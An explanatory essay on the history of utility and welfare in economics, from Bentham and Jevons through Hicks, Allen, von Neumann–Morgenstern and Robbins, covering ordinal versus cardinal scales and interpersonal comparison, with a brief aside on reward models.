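# The ordinalist turn in economics: how preference satisfaction became the standard of welfare, and what reward modelling took from it

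## What economists meant by utility and welfare before the 1930s

Economists usually use "utility" for what a person gets out of goods and "welfare" for how well off people are. The meaning of both words changed between the 1890s and the 1950s. In the 1890s, most English-speaking economists took utility to be an amount of pleasure or satisfaction that a person feels. By the 1950s, most of them used the word for the order in which a person ranks the available options, and made no claim about feelings. This change is called the ordinalist revolution because a ranking puts options in order without measuring how much utility each one gives.

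In *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920), the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou treated welfare as a total of satisfaction, added up across people. He argued that taxing the richest families more heavily and spending the money on the poorest raises welfare, provided national output does not fall. He reasoned that moving income from a rich person to a poor person of similar temperament satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones, and so "must increase the aggregate sum of satisfaction".

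Many economists of 1950 would have declined to answer because they refused to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Pigou (1951) explained in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* how little they could still conclude. They could say that a group's welfare had risen if one person had more of something and nobody had less of anything, provided that desires stayed the same. Transfers between rich and poor, like the one in the example, leave the rich with less, so these economists could not judge them without adding a moral judgement of their own.

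### Utility as a feeling

The older conception came from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by the pleasure and pain they produce. He proposed adding up the values of all the pleasures and all the pains separately and comparing the totals. He held that a pleasure's value to the person who has it depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act as a whole, he also considered its fecundity (the chance that more feelings of the same kind follow), its purity (the chance that opposite feelings do not) and its extent (the number of people it affects).

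In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), William Stanley Jevons used this list as the basis for a mathematical economics whose object was to "maximise happiness". He kept Bentham's first four items and left the other three to moral theory. Extent, one of the three he left out, matters a good deal for what came later because it is the only item that requires adding one person's pleasure to another's.

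Jevons gave a feeling two dimensions, intensity and time, so two days at the same level of happiness count for twice as much as one. To measure the feeling in an experience, we can divide the experience into minutes and draw a rectangle for each, one minute wide and as tall as the feeling is intense. The total area of the rectangles is the quantity of feeling. In modern notation, if I(t) is the intensity at time t, the quantity of pleasure between times m and n is the integral of I(t) from m to n.

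Measuring the height of the rectangles would require a unit of pleasure, which Jevons admitted is "difficult even to conceive". He replied that physicists cannot observe gravity directly either, but measure it by the swing of a pendulum. "The will is our pendulum", he wrote, and the price lists of the markets record its swings. He also argued that units only help people to compare quantities, and that people can compare their own pleasures without them. Moreover, his theory depends on cases where two feelings are nearly equal. A buyer stops buying when a little more of the good would please him no more than the money it costs. A labourer stops working when the pain of working longer equals the pleasure of what he would earn. Jevons therefore never had to estimate the total pleasure that someone gets from a commodity.

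He seems not to have noticed how much he concedes in this last reply. If the theory relies only on judgements of "more", "less" and "equal", it may not need quantities of pleasure at all.

Of comparing the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another, Jevons wrote, "I see no means by which such comparison can be accomplished". One person might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but nobody could ever discover it if the ratio were the same in all directions. To reconstruct his reasoning, suppose that B feels everything a thousand times more strongly than A. B's pleasure in bread is a thousand times greater, but so is B's weariness at work, so the two balance at the same point as they do for A. B therefore buys the same things and works the same hours as A. Jevons could infer feelings only from choices, so he had no way to detect the difference.

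Jevons expressed this doubt about comparing people some sixty years before it became orthodoxy in the 1930s. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) takes its title from the passage where he did so. The doubt did not trouble him as an economist, because to explain a purchase he only needed to suppose that a person weighs their own motives against each other. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands, 2007) finds the same attitude among nearly all the early contributors to marginal utility theory, who might want comparisons between people for social policy but did not need them to explain what consumers do. Yet Jevons also accepted utilitarian morals, with the happiness of mankind as the test of right and wrong, and it is hard to see how anyone could apply that test without the comparison he thought impossible.

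In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed a unit for measuring pleasure, the just-perceivable increment, which is the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He held that all such increments are equal. If someone preferred one to another, he argued, the preference would have to rest on a difference in pleasure, but then the preferred increment would contain at least two noticeable steps and would not be a smallest one. Edgeworth offered this argument without claiming it was a proof. He gave the equality of increments the same standing as the rule in probability theory that cases count as equally likely when we see no difference between them, "a principle on which we are agreed to act", though one might struggle to give a reason for it.

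To make the idea of measurement definite, Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument, the hedonimeter, which would record the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a photographic trace on a moving surface. As in Jevons's diagram, the quantity of happiness between two dates is the area between the trace and the zero line.

Edgeworth measured the pleasure of several people by its intensity, its duration and the number of people who feel it. Anyone who experiences a unit of intensity for a unit of time is to "count for one". Number and duration can be measured with a census and a clock, but intensity is hard to measure. Edgeworth answered Jevons by arguing that a man who compares his own pleasures already relies on an axiom he cannot prove, and that comparing them with other people's takes an axiom of the same kind. He accepted that judgements about others are less certain, but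 argued that there can be many more of them, which can make up for the uncertainty, just as many readings from a poor instrument can be as good as a few from a better one.

The appeal to averages does not answer Jevons's objection. Averaging removes errors that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but Jevons had imagined a constant factor that multiplies everything one person feels. To compare people, Edgeworth needs the axiom that one person's smallest noticeable step is worth as much as anyone else's, and a sceptic can reject it. Even if accepted, the axiom does not lead to Pigou's later conclusion. Edgeworth compared people to engines that turn fuel into energy with different efficiency, and thought that those more capable of pleasure should have more of the means to it. Pigou rules out that result by assuming that the rich and the poor person are "of similar temperament".

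### Money as the measuring rod

Alfred Marshall, Pigou's teacher at Cambridge, was less interested in such instruments. His *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, describes utility as "correlative to Desire or Want". He held that nobody can measure a desire directly, but that economists can measure it indirectly by the price a person is willing to pay to fulfil it.

Money can measure satisfaction only for small changes in one person's position. Pigou gave the example of a man with £1,000 a year. If he spends £2 on a little more of one good and £1 on a little more of another, he probably expects about twice as much satisfaction from the first purchase. But nobody supposes that his whole £1,000 gives him only a thousand times the satisfaction of the last pound he spends, because the early pounds buy food and shelter. A pound also does not represent the same amount of satisfaction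 in a poor household as in a rich one.

Pigou built his subject on the part of life that can be measured in money. His 1912 book *Wealth and Welfare* identified welfare with the good, as *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend* recounts. *On Pigou's Wealth and Welfare* (2017) lists two propositions from the same book, that welfare includes only states of consciousness and that it can be greater or less. Economic welfare was the part of welfare connected with earning and spending the national income. By 1951 he had separated welfare from goodness and used "welfare" to mean satisfactions. He left open that a government might rightly prefer a situation with less welfare and more goodness. He never thought that a state should care only about economic welfare, and he named liberty and family life among the other goods.

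### Three meanings of one word

By the 1930s, "utility" already had two meanings and was acquiring a third. It could mean the pleasure or satisfaction someone gets, or the strength of a desire, as in Marshall's definition. The newer meaning was an index of preference, a set of numbers that records how a person ranks options.

One of Pigou's illustrations shows how preference, strength of desire and satisfaction can differ. Two undergraduates, alike in temperament, make the same tour of the Continent, one in youth hostels and the other in luxury hotels, and each is used to his own way of living. Pigou saw no reason to think that the rich one has the better time. If the rich student, offered both tours, would choose the hotels and would pay £50 rather than give them up, then the hotels rank higher on an index of preference, and the strength of his desire, in money, is £50. Yet because each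 student is used to how he lives, there may be no difference in how they feel. Pigou noted that a man can prefer more to less at every moment and still be no happier for having it. He also complained that some economists used "utility" for both satisfaction and desiredness, although people often desire things that disappoint them.

Jevons himself had blurred the line between pleasure as a feeling and pleasure as a motive. He remarked that if we call any motive that attracts us "pleasure" and any motive that deters us "pain", it becomes impossible to deny that pleasure and pain govern all action. That is true, but only because "pleasure" now means whatever moves people to act rather than a feeling.

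The philosopher John Broome writes in *Lessons from economics* that economists use "utility" both for a person's good or wellbeing and for the value of a function that represents the person's preferences. Under the second definition, one option has greater utility than another if and only if the person prefers it. People's preferences therefore maximise their utility by definition, but this doesn't tell us whether they are happy or whether their lives go well. Broome thinks the double usage has encouraged economists to move from "she prefers it" to "it is better for her" without an argument, and he advises philosophers not to use the word for a person's good.

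### Places in a race and degrees of temperature

The dispute over measurement is about how much information a set of numbers carries. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They show who finished ahead of whom but not by how much, so the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second or by ten minutes. Numbering the first three finishers 1, 7 and 50 instead of 1, 2 and 3 would give the same information. Ordinal utility is also like this, and any change to the numbers that preserves their order preserves all the information they carry.

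Temperatures in degrees give more information than a ranking. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second gap is twice the first on both scales (20 against 10, and 36 against 18). But 20 is twice 10 while 68 is not twice 50, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on these scales. A scale of this type is called cardinal. Its zero and the size of its unit are arbitrary, but changing them leaves the ratios between differences the same. If u is a cardinal utility function, then au + b carries the same information for any positive number a and any number b.

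When Pigou denied in 1951 that satisfactions are "measurable", he gave up the claim that one satisfaction is some definite multiple of another. He still held that one difference in satisfaction can be greater or less than another, and that the scale has no natural base line. Under fairly mild further conditions, this amounts to cardinal utility in the sense just given, though a modern reader can mistake his denial for agreement with the ordinalists.

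Neither scale is enough for comparing people. If a policy moves Ann from 10 to 14 on her cardinal scale and Ben from 50 to 47 on his, the total rises by 1. But Ben's unit is arbitrary. Doubling all his numbers changes nothing about Ben, yet he now falls from 100 to 94 and the total drops by 2. Whether the policy raises or lowers the total therefore depends on a choice of units that has no basis in fact. The starting numbers also don't show that Ben was better off than Ann, because adding 100 to every number on her scale would be just as valid and would put her ahead.

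Nothing yet links the two scales. Comparing Ann's gain with Ben's loss requires a common unit, but judging which of them is better off requires only a common ranking, for which the numbers need not be cardinal. Comparability between people is therefore separate from measurability within one person, and an economist can accept either without the other.

Pigou also distinguished what is comparable in principle from what anyone can compare in fact. If every thermometer were destroyed, one day would still be hotter than another. A single person's choices show, at least roughly, which of their satisfactions is greater, but there is no such test between persons. A parent may choose a treat for one son over a treat for the other, but only after judging which boy would enjoy it more, and that judgement is the comparison in question. Pigou instead presumed that large groups of people, such as the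 citizens of Birmingham and the citizens of Leeds, are probably alike in ways we cannot test because they are alike in ways we can.

### Three views of what makes a life go well

Philosophers sort theories of welfare into three main families. Mental-state theories hold that how well a life goes depends only on the experiences in it. Preference-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes better the more the person's preferences are fulfilled, whether or not the person feels any different. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship or health, make a life better even for someone who neither wants nor enjoys them.

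Pigou was close to the mental-state view, since he placed a person's economic welfare "in his state of mind or consciousness". An index of preference belongs to none of the three, because it only records rankings. An economist who treats it as a measure of welfare has to add a premise, and Broome identifies two that would be enough. One is the preference-satisfaction view. The other is that people form their preferences by working out what is better for them, in which case the ranking is evidence of their good but does not constitute it. Someone who holds the mental-state view could accept the second premise, but only for people who correctly predict what they will enjoy.

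## Ordinal utility: why choices fix a ranking but not quantities

Jevons based his economics on quantities of pleasure that he could not measure, and then conceded that buyers and sellers mostly need to tell more pleasure from less. Between 1892 and 1934, a few economists developed this idea and found that many different sets of utility numbers describe exactly the same choices, so a person's choices cannot identify one particular set.

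### Fisher replaces pleasure with desire

In his 1892 Yale thesis, *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices*, the American economist Irving Fisher rejected Edgeworth's unit of pleasure, the smallest increase a person can notice. He remarked that a physicist would go wrong if he defined the unit of force as the smallest muscular sensation. Fisher wanted to define utility in terms of goods and what people do with them. He took one postulate from psychology, "Each individual acts as he desires", and left it to psychologists to say whether people desire things for pleasure, from duty or out of fear.

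Fisher defined utility by preference, whereas Jevons and Edgeworth had used utility to explain preference. On Fisher's definition, ten yards of calico have more utility for a man than two pounds of sugar if he would rather have the calico, and the same utility if he prefers neither.

Near the end of the thesis, Fisher asked which properties of utility an economist needs in order to explain prices. If every combination of goods is a point on a map, an arrow at each point can show the direction in which the consumer would most like to move. Fisher found that only the arrows' directions, not their lengths, affect what people buy. An economist can therefore explain prices without comparing different people's utilities, comparing one person's marginal utility (the extra utility from a little more of a good) at different points on the map, or even assuming that total utility exists.

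### One ranking, many sets of numbers

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued in his *Manuel d'économie politique* (1909) that even if total utility exists, its size is largely indeterminate. He put the proof in a mathematical appendix, and many readers missed its importance. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (1934), the economists Hicks and Allen restated the proof in words and set out to rebuild the theory of demand on it.

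If we know how much utility a person would get from every combination of goods, we can work out how they rank the combinations, assuming they prefer more utility to less, but we cannot work out the utilities from the ranking. Hicks, who wrote the verbal half of the article, numbered five successively better positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. He held that, as far as anyone's behaviour could show, any increasing series would do "absolutely as well as any other".

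An indifference curve joins all the combinations that a person ranks as equally good, much as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. The person's choices reveal the curves and which way is up, but not the heights.

Different sets of utility numbers can represent the same ranking. Suppose Ann ranks combinations of bread and oil by multiplying the two quantities, so her utility from x loaves and y pints is U = xy. The square root of xy and the square of xy increase whenever xy does, so they rank all the combinations in the same order. The table gives the three sets of numbers for four pints of oil and one to four loaves.

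| Loaves | xy | Square root of xy | Square of xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 3.46 | 144 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.00 | 256 |

In the xy column, every extra loaf adds 4. In the square-root column, the second loaf adds 0.83 and the fourth adds 0.54. In the last column, the second adds 48 and the fourth adds 112. The marginal utility of bread is therefore constant, falling or rising depending on which column we use, and nothing Ann buys gives us a reason to prefer one column to another.

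The marginal rate of substitution does not depend on this choice. It is the amount of oil that just compensates Ann for losing a small unit of bread, and it equals the marginal utility of bread divided by that of oil. For xy, the marginal utilities of bread and oil are y and x. For the square root they are ½√(y/x) and ½√(x/y), and for the square they are 2xy² and 2x²y. The ratio is y/x in all three cases. This is because replacing U by F(U), where F is any smooth function with a positive slope, multiplies both marginal utilities by F′(U), which cancels when we divide.

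This ratio is enough to work out what Ann buys. She gains by trading until her marginal rate of substitution equals the ratio of the prices. With £16, and with bread at £2 a loaf and oil at £1 a pint, she buys four loaves and eight pints, where y/x equals the price ratio of 2. Her utility is 32. She could also afford three loaves and ten pints, or five loaves and six pints, but each of these gives only 30. Squaring 32 and 30, or taking their square roots, does not change which is larger.

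Andreas (2010), in *The Cardinalist Manifesto*, objects that the marginal rate of substitution is itself cardinal. He argues that it is a ratio of two utility measurements, and that such ratios have no more meaning on an ordinal scale than ratios of Fahrenheit temperatures. The objection fails because of the cancellation, which leaves the ratio of two marginal utilities at the same point unchanged under every smooth relabelling of the kind just described. Hicks and Allen also defined the rate directly as a quantity of goods, without mentioning utility. They could not allow a marginal utility by itself, or a ratio of marginal utilities taken at two different points. Hicks preferred the new term partly because, when economists write about marginal utilities, the two halves of the ratio have "an almost irresistible tendency to wander apart".

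### What replaced diminishing marginal utility

Earlier economists had assumed that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. The table shows why an ordinalist cannot say this. Hicks and Allen replaced the assumption with a condition on the shape of the indifference curves. Suppose Ann has four loaves and three pints of oil, and we take away one loaf at a time while keeping her equally well off, so that xy stays at 12. She needs one more pint to make up for the fourth loaf, two more for the third and six more for the second. She needs more oil to replace a loaf when she has fewer loaves left.

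Hicks and Allen called this the principle of increasing marginal rate of substitution because they followed the person as she gave up bread. Hicks's *Value and Capital* (1939) called the same condition "diminishing marginal rate of substitution", following her as she acquired bread instead. Without this condition, a point where the marginal rate equals the price ratio might be the worst point on the budget line instead of the best.

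The new condition can hold even when the old law fails. If we use the square of xy, the marginal utility of both goods rises, yet Ann still buys a mixture of the two. Pareto at first also required the marginal rate to rise when a person gets more oil and keeps the same amount of bread. This would rule out inferior goods, which people buy less of as they become richer. Hicks pointed out that such goods are common and that the theory can easily accommodate them.

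With these tools Hicks and Allen could break down the effect of a price change. A fall in the price of bread makes the buyer richer, and it also makes bread cheap compared with other goods. If k is the share of income spent on bread, they showed that

price elasticity = k × income elasticity + (1 − k) × elasticity of substitution.

The price elasticity is the percentage by which purchases of a good rise when its price falls by one per cent, and the income elasticity is the percentage by which they rise when income rises by one per cent. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one good replaces another along an indifference curve. Ann spends half her income on bread, and her income elasticity and elasticity of substitution are both 1, so a one per cent fall in the price of bread raises her purchases of it by about one per cent.

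The formula also explains why poor families might buy less bread when its price falls, a puzzle that Marshall had discussed. This can happen if bread takes up much of their income, they buy less of it when they are better off, and they have no close substitute for it. The income term is then negative and large enough to outweigh the other term. Since the theory can explain even this exception without quantities of utility, there is good evidence that the study of demand does not need them.

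### Complements need a third good

Economists who adopted ordinal utility had to give up the old definition of complementary goods. Edgeworth and Pareto had counted two goods as complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and as competitive if more of one lowers it. For Ann, with U = xy, the marginal utility of bread is y, the amount of oil, so bread and oil count as complementary. But log x + log y ranks every combination with positive amounts of both goods in the same order as xy, and it makes the marginal utility of bread 1/x, which oil does not affect. The function −1/(xy) also gives that order, but it makes the marginal utility of bread 1/(x²y), which falls as oil increases. Ann's choices are the same under all three functions, yet the goods come out as complementary, independent or competitive depending on which one is used.

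Hicks and Allen's new definition requires at least three goods. Suppose the price of tea falls, and we take away just enough of the buyer's income to leave her no better off than before. If she now buys more tea and less of both milk and coffee, milk competes with tea. If she buys more tea and milk but less coffee, milk is complementary with tea against coffee. We can observe these changes in what she buys. With only two goods, neither can be complementary with the other, because a buyer who gets more of one and stays equally well off must give up some of the other.

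### From "not needed" to "not there"

Pareto showed that choices between bundles of goods cannot single out one set of utility numbers. Hicks called this result a "demonstration of the immeasurability of utility", but the proof doesn't rule out quantities of utility that choices can't determine. In the same way, each runner in a race takes a definite time, even though we can't work out the times from the finishing order.

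In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) divide ordinalism into three claims: that utility numbers only represent preferences, that preferences consist only in ranking options, and that choices reveal nothing beyond that ranking. The first claim is compatible with cardinal utility if a person can also prefer one thing to another by more or by less. To conclude that utility is merely ordinal, an economist has to exclude such degrees of preference. Hicks did so in 1939, when he allowed himself the indifference map and "nothing more". Baccelli and Mongin point out that economists of Pareto's school never made clear whether they were reporting what "preference" means or imposing a restriction because it suited their theory.

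An ordinalist can reply that scientists should not assume quantities that make no difference to anything they observe. This rule is reasonable for someone who studies only demand, but it gives no reason to deny that the quantities exist if other evidence bears on them or if researchers in another subject need them.

Fisher never took the extra step. In the first part of his thesis, he had tried to construct a unit of utility, the util, from desire alone. Suppose a man who eats 100 loaves a year values the 100th at three pints of oil. If he ate 150 loaves and had the same stock of oil, he would value the last loaf at two pints. Fisher would then count the 150th loaf as two-thirds as useful as the 100th.

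The method assumes that the usefulness of oil does not depend on how much bread the man has. Fisher warned that if this assumption fails, two applications of the method could disagree. The man's answers are also those that someone like Ann would give with 300 pints of oil, and they fit the utility function log x + log y, in which the two goods are independent. But the utility function xy fits the same choices and gives every loaf the same marginal utility. Fisher's unit therefore depends on assuming independence, which the choices alone do not establish.

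In *Irving Fisher, Ragnar Frisch, and the Elusive Quest for Measurable Utility*, Dimand (2023) recounts that Fisher returned to the problem in 1927, and that he and the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch looked for a class of goods that was independent in this sense. They never found one, but they kept looking because they wanted to know how steeply an income tax should rise with income. Under a principle of Edgeworth's, a just tax takes the same amount of utility from everyone, and a ranking is not enough to identify that tax.

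Suppose two people have incomes of £100 and £1,000, the same utility scale applies to both, and the poorer one pays £10. Equal sacrifice, in which both lose the same amount of utility, requires the richer person to pay £10 if utility is proportional to income, £100 if it is the logarithm of income, and about £526 if it is −1/income. All three scales rank more income above less, so that ranking alone does not determine how much the richer person should pay.

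Edgeworth had cited doctrines of this kind as a reason to keep utility measurable. Hicks replied in a footnote that economists could give up measurement without giving up the doctrines, which could return later as a special case "depending on the introduction of a particular ethical postulate". Edgeworth thought better measurement might establish equal sacrifice as a fact. Under Hicks's proposal, the tax rules depend on somebody choosing a utility scale on moral grounds, and a person who would choose a different scale has not made a factual mistake about the taxpayers.

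### Ranking the gaps between options

Pareto remarked in the *Manuel* that a consumer can know whether moving from one combination of goods to a second satisfies him more than moving from a third to a fourth. Such comparisons give more than a ranking, but Pareto set them aside as too imprecise for science.

Comparisons of the gaps between options would rule out most of Hicks's series. Suppose Ann says that the step from her worst option to her middle one matters to her exactly as much as the step from the middle one to the best. The numbers 1, 2, 3 fit what she says, but 1, 4, 9 do not, because their steps are 3 and 5. With a rich enough range of options, we can give the worst option 0 and the best 100, give 50 to the option she places halfway between them, and keep halving the gaps in the same way. The result is a cardinal scale, because only the zero and the unit remain arbitrary.

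The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in 1934 that a ranking of gaps always gives cardinal numbers. His proof was unsound. With only three options, the numbers 0, 1, 3 and 0, 1, 10 both make the upper gap larger, yet no change of zero and unit turns one set into the other. The mathematician Franz Alt repaired the argument in 1936 by stating axioms for a ranking of pairs of options and proving that they lead to cardinal numbers.

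Roy Allen raised a different objection in 1935. He accepted that people might rank gaps, but thought that no act of choice could show this and that the only evidence was introspection or what people said when asked. But even ordinalists found the comparisons easy to make. Lionel Robbins, the London economist who argued against comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, admitted that his preference for a Rembrandt over a Holbein was far weaker than his preference for a Holbein over a Munnings. The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* replies that choices demonstrate only the ranking of the three painters, an argument like Allen's that it attributes to Lange. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Robbins was wrong about the gaps.

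Moscati (2013), in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis*, argues that cardinal utility first entered economics through Pareto's question about ranking transitions. According to Moscati (2011), Jevons and his contemporaries Carl Menger and Léon Walras thought that measuring a thing meant counting the units it contains, as we do with length. That requires a true zero as well as a unit, which is more than cardinal utility in the modern sense requires. Moscati's book *Measuring Utility* (2018) covers the history from the 1870s to the 1980s, and Herfeld, in *What We Learn and Do Not Learn from Ivan Moscati’s Historical Account*, calls it the first comprehensive history of the subject.

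### Ranking lotteries

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived cardinal utilities using only choices between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. If a person's ranking of lotteries meets certain conditions, we can assign each prize a number u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, the probability-weighted average of u.

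Suppose Ann is indifferent between £400 for certain and a lottery that gives her a 60 per cent chance of £1,000 and otherwise nothing. We are free to set u at 0 for nothing and 1 for £1,000. The lottery then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so £400 must also have a utility of 0.6. We can now predict that she will choose £400 over an even chance of £1,000 or nothing, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

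Squaring the numbers now gives a wrong prediction. The utilities of the three prizes would become 0, 0.36 and 1, and the original lottery, still worth 0.6, would rank above £400, although Ann is indifferent between them. If we instead multiply each original number by 10 and add 5, the prizes get 5, 11 and 15. The lottery is then worth 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11, the same as £400. Only a change of zero and unit, like this one, always keeps the predictions right.

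Economists in the 1950s argued over whether these numbers were really cardinal. Baccelli and Mongin trace much of the confusion to a failure to distinguish the utilities of prizes from the average scores of lotteries. Squaring the prizes' utilities before averaging can change how the lotteries rank, but squaring the averages afterwards leaves the ranking the same. Ann's £400 and her even chance score 0.6 and 0.5, and their squares, 0.36 and 0.25, rank them the same way. The lotteries' scores are therefore ordinal, like xy, while the prizes' utilities are cardinal only if we agree to evaluate lotteries by averaging.

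The theorem's conditions were also controversial, most of all independence, which requires that if Ann prefers A to B, she also prefers an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C. Lenfant's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement* describes how the American economist Paul Samuelson first thought this condition arbitrary, then accepted it after the statistician Leonard Savage restated it. The French economist Maurice Allais remained opposed, and at a 1952 conference in Paris he called for a more realistic theory of risk.

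### Strength of preference or attitude to risk

Ann's numbers seem to show that she cares more about the first £400 than about the next £600, since the first step adds 0.6 and the second only 0.4. Her choices also provide an argument for this. She prefers £400 for certain to an even chance of £1,000 or nothing, which rearranges to u(£400) − u(£0) > u(£1,000) − u(£400). Many in the debate concluded that lotteries measure how strongly people prefer one thing to another. If so, Allen was wrong to think that choices could never reveal strength of preference.

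But Ann might have made the same choices for another reason. Suppose that every pound matters equally to her, so that £400 is worth 0.4 on a scale of how strongly she wants things, and that she dislikes risk. Her dislike of risk could be just strong enough to make £400 for certain as attractive as a 60 per cent chance of £1,000. More generally, let v be the strength of her preferences and let φ be an increasing function that represents her caution. Her choices between lotteries reveal only the combination u = φ(v), and we can divide it between v and φ in countless ways. This is the same kind of problem we had with xy, since the new evidence fixes u but not v.

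Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that combining prizes with probabilities narrows the acceptable sets of numbers "to precisely the same extent" as Pareto's ranking of transitions would have. This is correct, but two scales can have the same mathematical form and measure different things, as scales of temperature and calendar dates do. *Expected utility* (2002) reports that the two men denied that their utility had any normative significance. Savage warned readers not to confuse it with the older idea of utility without risk.

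In 1954 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg insisted that a "thing" is "what is measured by a particular operation". By this standard, asking people to compare gaps between options and offering them lotteries measure different things, so anyone who wants to use lotteries to measure strength of preference has to show that the two methods' results agree. Others, including Milton Friedman, wanted the numbers only for predicting choices under risk and did not care what they stood for. According to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (2023), whether the numbers correspond to anything in the mind remains an open question.

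Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend the idea that choices can reveal strength of preference, drawing on the philosopher Patrick Suppes. In 1955 Suppes and Muriel Winet imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer, and who may exchange either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she prefers to exchange the toaster, that step is apparently the larger improvement, and no gamble is involved. But she is choosing between owning a waffle iron with a waxer and owning a toaster with a blender, so we can infer the size of the steps only if the value of each pair is the sum of the values of its parts, which is Fisher's assumption of independence again. Reward models rely on another method, inferring strength of preference from how often a person chooses one option over another.

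If exchanges and lotteries gave the same utility differences, it would be harder to attribute the results to attitudes to risk. Suppes tested lotteries with Donald Davidson and Sidney Siegel in a study published in 1957. They needed an event that their subjects thought exactly as likely as not and did not care about for its own sake, but people seemed to have preferences even between heads and tails. The experimenters therefore used a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces, and measured utilities for gains and losses of a few cents. The results did not settle whether people maximise expected utility. Suppes and the psychologist Duncan Luce wrote in 1965 that they knew of no experiment that had tried to measure utility differences using exchanges.

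## Robbins's argument against comparing one person's satisfaction with another's

Lotteries and comparisons of gaps can at most give each person a scale of their own. Pigou's case for taxing the rich to help the poor needs more, because it requires weighing one person's loss against another's gain. Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no science could make this comparison. His critics concentrated on that claim, but he left it almost unchanged in the second edition of 1935.

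### The argument for redistribution

Robbins wrote out the argument he was attacking so that readers could see where it goes wrong. It runs as follows:

1. The more a person has of anything, the less they value an additional unit of it.
2. So the more real income a person has, the less they value additional income.
3. So the marginal utility of a rich person's income is less than that of a poor person's.
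4. So transfers from rich to poor increase total utility, provided they do not appreciably affect production.
5. So such transfers are "economically justified".

Robbins rejected the step from the second line to the third because the first two lines are about one person who has more or less, while the third is about two different people. He also rejected the last line. Even if a transfer raised total utility, it would not follow that anyone ought to make it unless society ought to raise total utility, and economics cannot establish that.

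Suppose A has £1,000 a year, B has £2,000, and the state moves £100 from B to A. If each person's utility is the logarithm of their income, A gains 0.095 and B loses 0.051, so the total rises by 0.044. If B instead feels everything ten times as strongly, he loses 0.513 and the total falls by 0.418. B would make the same choices in both cases, even between lotteries, because multiplying his utilities by ten only changes the unit. The transfer raises the total only if B feels things less than about 1.86 times as strongly as A, and the first two lines of the argument do not establish whether this is so.

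An ordinalist could have rejected the argument at an earlier step, because Ann's purchases are consistent with rising, constant or falling marginal utility of income, just as they are with any of the three for bread. Robbins noted that we can't infer anything about total satisfaction from the shape of indifference curves, but he relied mainly on the difficulty of comparing people, which remains even if everyone's utility is cardinal.

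### A dispute that asking cannot settle

Robbins began his own argument with what economists need to know to explain trade. When he buys a loaf for sixpence, they compare the loaf's importance to him with that of the other things sixpence would buy. They can also compare the order of his preferences with that of the baker's. They never need to know whether he gets more satisfaction from the bread than the baker gets from the sixpence.

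He then contrasted two disagreements. In the first, you and I disagree about whether A prefers n to m at certain prices. We can ask A or, if we distrust his introspection, offer him the choice and watch what he does. In the second, we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. If we ask them, each may claim to have more than the other. Testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and A can examine only his own mind. Robbins concluded that comparing the two involves "an element of conventional valuation" and is therefore "essentially normative".

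Robbins admitted that people compare satisfactions every day, but thought these comparisons rely on conventions that vary with time and place. For public finance, Western democracies assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, just as their courts assume that people are equally responsible for what they do. Robbins imagined a man from another civilisation who claims that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as an inferior caste. Robbins wrote that we might laugh at him, or say that his view leads to unjust privilege, but "we could not show that he was wrong in any objective sense". In the example above, a factor of ten would reverse the conclusion about the transfer.

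The caste example shows at most that no test can settle the matter. Robbins needs a further step to conclude that the comparison is a value judgement, because factual claims can also be untestable. Nobody can now find out whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon, but guessing that he did is not a value judgement. Robbins himself wrote that the case for redistribution rests on assumptions which, "whether they are true or false", can never be verified, and only a factual claim can be true or false in the way he seems to mean.

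Two pages later Robbins called the comparison normative, but by then he had changed the question from how much satisfaction A has to whether A's preference "stands above B's in order of importance". Ranking preferences by importance requires a value judgement, which measuring satisfaction need not. A person could believe that the members of one caste feel ten times as much satisfaction as everyone else and still deny that they matter more.

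### What Robbins did not reject

Robbins did not object to economists referring to mental states. He accepted A's report of his own preferences as scientific evidence, and he called behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only observable behaviour, a "queer cult". In another chapter he argued that economists cannot explain prices without psychological facts, because prices today depend on what people expect prices to be tomorrow, and he asked, "How can we observe what a man thinks is going to happen?"

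Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, quotes Robbins as holding in 1934 that science should leave out whatever we cannot observe directly, including valuation. In the 1935 edition of the *Essay*, Robbins uses nearly the same words to describe his opponents' view, which he then rejects. The economists who removed mental states from the theory of choice went further than his argument requires.

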